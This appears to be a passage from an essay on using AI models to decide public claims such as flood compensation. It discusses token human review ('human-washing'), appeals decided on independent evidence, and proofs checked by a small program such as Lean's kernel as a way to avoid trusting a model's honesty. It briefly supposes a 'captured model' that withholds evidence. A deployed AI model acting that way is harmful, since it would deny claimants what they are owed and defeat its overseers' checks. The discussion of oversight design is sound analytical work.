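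The public may not notice if human review is only a formality. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to rate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference overall, even if the reviewer barely looked at the case, although the effect was only partial among Black liberals. The researchers call this danger "human-washing". A registry could satisfy most of its critics with an appeal office that approved every decision the model made.

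An official who does look closely may still see only what the model saw. Kota's three models shared this weakness when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of their ten sources mentioned it, and all three said "no". A careful person with the same sources would probably have said "no" too. If a broken river gauge led the model to reject 400 families, an official who consulted the same gauge would reject them again.

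The registry should have officials decide appeals before they see the model's verdict, using evidence the model didn't use. For a flood claim, an official would visit the house. If the model rejects 300,000 claims a year, 11.5% of the claimants appeal, and each visit takes a working day, the registry would need about 157 officials for the 34,500 visits. It could reduce that number by having an official visit one house on a street and apply the findings to the neighbors' claims. Reviewing appeals this way would cost much less than reviewing a million claims, but it would still use up a large part of what the registry hoped to save.

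### Evidence that a small program can check

A different approach is to ask the model for evidence that a simpler program can check, instead of a verdict. Mathematicians do this with Lean. An AI system may spend days searching for a proof using methods that nobody understands, but Lean's kernel only has to check the finished proof. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether the AI is honest or who trained it.

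People still have to trust the kernel, which had a bug that made it wrongly accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The people investigating the bug did not have to examine the AI or argue about its motives, but no similar investigation could settle whether a language model had misjudged a cracked wall.

This arrangement also removes the model's monopoly. If the law counted a deed as genuine when its signature, date and parcel number passed a published check, the claimant could assemble the evidence with any model, with a lawyer, or alone. Even if a captured model failed to find the evidence, someone else could still submit it.

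A short program can check some public claims, such as whether a bid arrived before the deadline, whether the prices add up and whether a certificate carries a valid signature. Kota points out that some of the questions his models found hard belong in this group. Whether Bitcoin was above $80,000 on a certain day is easy to look up in a price database, but the models were trying to work out such answers from web pages. Using the database means everyone has to trust it, much as they had to trust the Paris thermometer.

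Most disputes can't be checked this way, and better models won't change that. Somebody has to define exactly what would count as proof. Lean checks the statement it receives, and people must judge whether that statement matches what they meant. No one has written such a definition for "the flood destroyed this house", and any precise one would exclude some families who deserve the money. The evidence is also about the physical world, which a program can't inspect.

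Kota cites an old distinction from research on groups. In some tasks, a person with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others, while in judgmental tasks the majority tends to win whether or not it is right. Debate between AI models follows a similar pattern. In one experiment he cites, it raised accuracy in arithmetic from about 70% to 95%, but it did not help his own panel on prediction markets. Claims that someone can demonstrate seldom turn into long disputes, because the losing side can check the answer too. The claims that reach the appeal office will therefore mostly be judgmental, such as whether the crack in the family's wall was there before the flood.
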